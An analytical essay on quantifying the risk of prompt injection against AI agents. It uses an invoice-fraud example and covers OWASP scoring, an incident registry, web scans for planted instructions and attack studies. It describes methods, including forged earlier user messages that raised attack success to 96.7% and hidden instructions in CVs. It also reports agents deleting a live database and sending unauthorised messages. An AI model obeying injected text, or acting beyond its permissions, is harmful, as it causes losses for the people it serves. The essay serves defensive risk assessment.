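The second attack is rarer and succeeds a tenth as often, but its expected loss is more than five times as large. Most of that loss comes from the bookkeeper's delay in noticing the attack. If the bookkeeper noticed after a single payment, the expected loss would fall to €420 a year, less than half the late fees.

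The €5,040 is a yearly average. In about 19 years out of 20 the wholesaler would lose nothing to this attack, and in the other it would lose €100,800. A small firm that could not survive such a loss should worry about it more than it would about losing €5,040 every year.

### How OWASP scores severity

OWASP takes a different approach in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS. Version 0.8 starts from CVSS, the standard score from 0 to 10 for flaws in ordinary software, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

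Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1.00 if the system has weak defences or none, 0.83 for partial defences and 0.67 for strong ones.

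In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers without alerting anyone. The CVSS score is 2.1, which is low. With F at 6.5 and T at 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. This raises the score to 7.1, which OWASP classes as high.

The formula doesn't use measured success rates. CVSS partly accounts for how difficult an attack is, and T reflects whether anyone has demonstrated or used it. But an attack that works once in 200 attempts and one that works nearly every time both get a T of 0.97 if someone has published a working version. Proof that criminals were using the attack in the example would raise its score only from 7.1 to 7.2.

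OWASP defends the small step by arguing that an attack written in plain language needs little work to go from demonstration to use. That is reasonable for prompt injection, but it makes the score a weak guide to how often an attack happens. The defaults also raise scores, because OWASP tells assessors to assume a working demonstration and no effective defence unless they can show otherwise, and all ten worked examples are rated high or critical.

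In OWASP's scoring system, defences can reduce a flaw's score by a third at most. A flaw rated 9.9 would still get 6.6 after the strongest mitigation, even if tests showed that attacks almost never worked any more. OWASP calls this limit provisional and says it will revise it as firms report results.

The scores are also ordinal, so they rank flaws without measuring how much worse one is than another. OWASP warns against averaging them, and multiplying a score by the number of attacks would not give an expected loss. They are more useful for deciding what to fix first. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent before patching the underlying flaw. For example, the wholesaler could stop its assistant from editing bank details.

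### What the incident registry contains

The Agent Incident Registry comes closer to showing what has happened to real users than tests or severity scores do. Kumar and colleagues merged the duplicates among 602 reports, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

In 184 of the records (38%), the harm was realized, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence, as when the Replit coding agent deleted a live database. That count excludes a June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

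| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or vendor disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

The 38% therefore depends mostly on which kinds of reports the registry collected. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would drop to 27% even though no agent had become safer.

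The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Among records where a generative system acted, realized harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But records of observed attacks or accidents nearly always involve harm, and they make up 33 of the 59 records on autonomous agents, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. The difference in harm rates therefore doesn't show that autonomy makes agents seven times as dangerous.

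The 92 failures without an adversary matter because prompt injection tests can't reveal them. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark began with an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass every case and still delete a database without an attacker's prompting. However, the registry's totals imply that 44 of the 92 records concern physical machines that don't run on generative AI. Only 38 describe a generative agent that took the harmful action itself, and 34 of those involved actual harm.

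The closest evidence on misplaced human trust is the 36 records in which a person acted on a system's output. Harm occurred in 31 of them, or 86%. A bookkeeper who acts on an agent's correct summary, or who spots a false one, has nothing to report, so the 86% doesn't measure how often trusting an agent leads to harm.

OWASP's codes don't isolate the two threats any better. The 451 records within the scope of its list have 964 codes in total, so a count for ASI09 or ASI10 would include many events that also fall under other categories.

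### Why the registry cannot give a frequency

We can't calculate a frequency from the registry because it has no denominator, such as the number of agents in use or the number of tasks they completed. It also counts each event as one record regardless of harm, so a campaign that harmed thousands of people counts the same as a flaw that one researcher found.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the public version of the catalogue, warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The largest source is one security researcher's website. Among the 336 records where a generative system acted, 24% involved realized harm, but the share rises to 40% when Kumar and colleagues leave out the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

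The registry also can't show which safeguards work. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't specify whether a safeguard worked. Firms rarely announce that a control stopped an attack, so even if every failure were reported, the registry would still lack the cases where safeguards worked.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limitation on a smaller scale. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

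### Attacks found in the wild

The number of attempts, the first term in the expected loss, is the hardest to estimate. Researchers began to estimate it in 2026 by searching real content for planted instructions.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google scanned Common Crawl, a public archive that gathers two to three billion web pages a month. Some of the instructions it found were malicious, including attempts to steal credentials, delete a user's files and manipulate search results. Others were pranks or harmless guidance, such as a request that AI summaries tell users to check facts for themselves.

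Google reported that malicious prompt injection cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google did not find many uses of the advanced techniques described in recent research. It thought one instruction to delete all of a user's files was unlikely to work.

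The 32% is hard to use without its baseline. Detection is also difficult, because many of the texts that Google flagged came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. The scan looked for known kinds of attack and left out social media, so it could have missed new methods and a large share of the places agents read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier industry reports gave no estimate of prevalence.

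*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that hidden text on GitHub, the code-hosting site, comes mostly from projects that want to steer their own coding agents, rather than from attackers. It also cites an estimate that about 1% of real CVs contain hidden injections. At that rate, an employer whose agent reads 300 CVs would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one with an injection.

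The figure for CVs is valuable because it measures attempts among documents that agents actually process. We can't infer the rate for invoices from it, because invoice fraud requires a bank account and some knowledge of the supplier, while hiding a sentence in a CV takes no special skill. The figure also doesn't measure how often an agent reads the planted text and obeys it.

### Are falling rates making the risk manageable?

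There is some reason for optimism. Newer Claude models resisted Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning attacks much better than older ones did. Zou had watched contestants break every agent but still called recent models' progress on such tests "incredible" and was generally hopeful.

Firms also operate despite fraud that they can't eliminate. They used spending limits, second signatures and insurance against forged invoices long before bookkeepers had AI assistants. A separate check can make a low attack success rate much lower. If an attack gets past the assistant 0.5% of the time and past a payment check 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 5%, compared with 39% without the check.

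That calculation works only if the check doesn't fail for the same reason as the assistant. A bookkeeper who reads the assistant's summary is relying on the system the attacker has compromised, so a safer check is to phone the supplier on a number from the paper file. An increase in attacks could also outweigh a fall in the success rate. If the rate fell to a tenth of its current level while the number of attacks grew twentyfold, the number of successes would double.

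A low success rate may also reflect weak attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked it only to read email, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent one. Ordinary emails asking for a reply succeeded in 0.67% of cases. When another model wrote the emails and revised them after each failure, in three series of up to 15 attempts, the success rate rose to 96.7%.

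Most of that rise came from improving the emails, usually by adding a forged earlier message from the user. Repetition alone would explain little of it, since at 0.67% per attempt, 45 independent attempts would have only a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. The best of the revised emails also worked, unchanged, on three other models between 63% and 93% of the time.

Unlike an ordinary fraudster, the attacking model had access to the assistant's instructions and received feedback on every attempt. Sending an unwanted email is also a fairly mild harm. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a rate below 1% will last. The risk is most likely to be manageable where the firm has an independent check and the losses are small or reversible.

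### When one success is enough

For some harms, a low success rate is not very reassuring, because an attacker needs only one attempt to work. One record in the registry describes an exposed release token, a credential for publishing software, which someone used to publish an unauthorised version of a package. A single such theft can affect everyone who installs the package.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training can't remove the problem entirely. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same flow of information can be appropriate in one setting and wrong in another. An agent has to judge whether an action is appropriate in its setting, and an attacker can supply false facts that would make the action appropriate if they were true.

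Suppose an assistant receives two emails about new bank details, one from a supplier that has really changed banks and one from a fraudster. If it cannot verify either email and everything it can see is the same in both cases, it must accept both with the same probability, q. It then pays the fraudster with probability q and wrongly refuses the real supplier with probability 1 − q. These two error rates add up to 100%, so making the assistant more suspicious lowers the first only by raising the second by the same amount.

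The argument is sound, but it applies only when the two cases look identical to the agent. A phone call or a cryptographic signature can distinguish them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that defences are not futile and that their proof doesn't establish that such a pair of cases always exists. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision, since each verification method covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent.

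Clear rules can remove some of the ambiguity. In each of 100 scenarios without an attacker, an assistant received one request it was allowed to carry out and another that required writing to an outsider without approval. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message 65 times, GPT-5.4 34 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 six times. When the instructions stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent 12, but the other two models sent none. The same rule might not stop an attacker who forged the approval.

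Successful attacks could be rare even if they can never be eliminated, and imperfect defences are still worth having. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The impossibility argument is therefore more useful for designing systems than for estimating likely losses. A firm that expects an occasional attack to succeed should limit how much it can lose to any one attack.

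### Deciding without deployment data

A sceptic could reject all of these calculations, arguing that the inputs are guesses. In the example of the changed bank details, the expected loss is €504 per attempt, so the wholesaler's expected yearly loss is €504 if it faces one attempt a year and €50,400 if it faces 100. Even if the success rate were known exactly, not knowing the number of attempts would leave the yearly loss uncertain by a factor of 100. The success rate is uncertain too, because it comes from someone else's configuration and attacks.

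The sceptic is right to distrust published estimates of how many firms will suffer an attack or how much they will lose. Multiplying a competition's success rate by a number of users would produce a precise-looking but nearly meaningless figure.

But many decisions don't require a full estimate of risk. A firm choosing between two configurations can compare how often the same strong attacks succeed against each, because both are likely to face a similar, though unknown, number of attempts. It can also measure some of the missing numbers by counting the forged invoices that reach its mailbox and sending its assistant a few harmless forgeries.

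Sometimes a rough threshold is enough to decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile. Suppose that phoning suppliers about every change of bank details would cost the wholesaler €2,000 a year in staff time and would stop this fraud completely. At an expected loss of €504 per attempt, the calls pay for themselves if at least four forged notices arrive each year. If the assistant's true failure rate were 5% instead of 0.5%, one forged notice every two and a half years would be enough to justify the calls.
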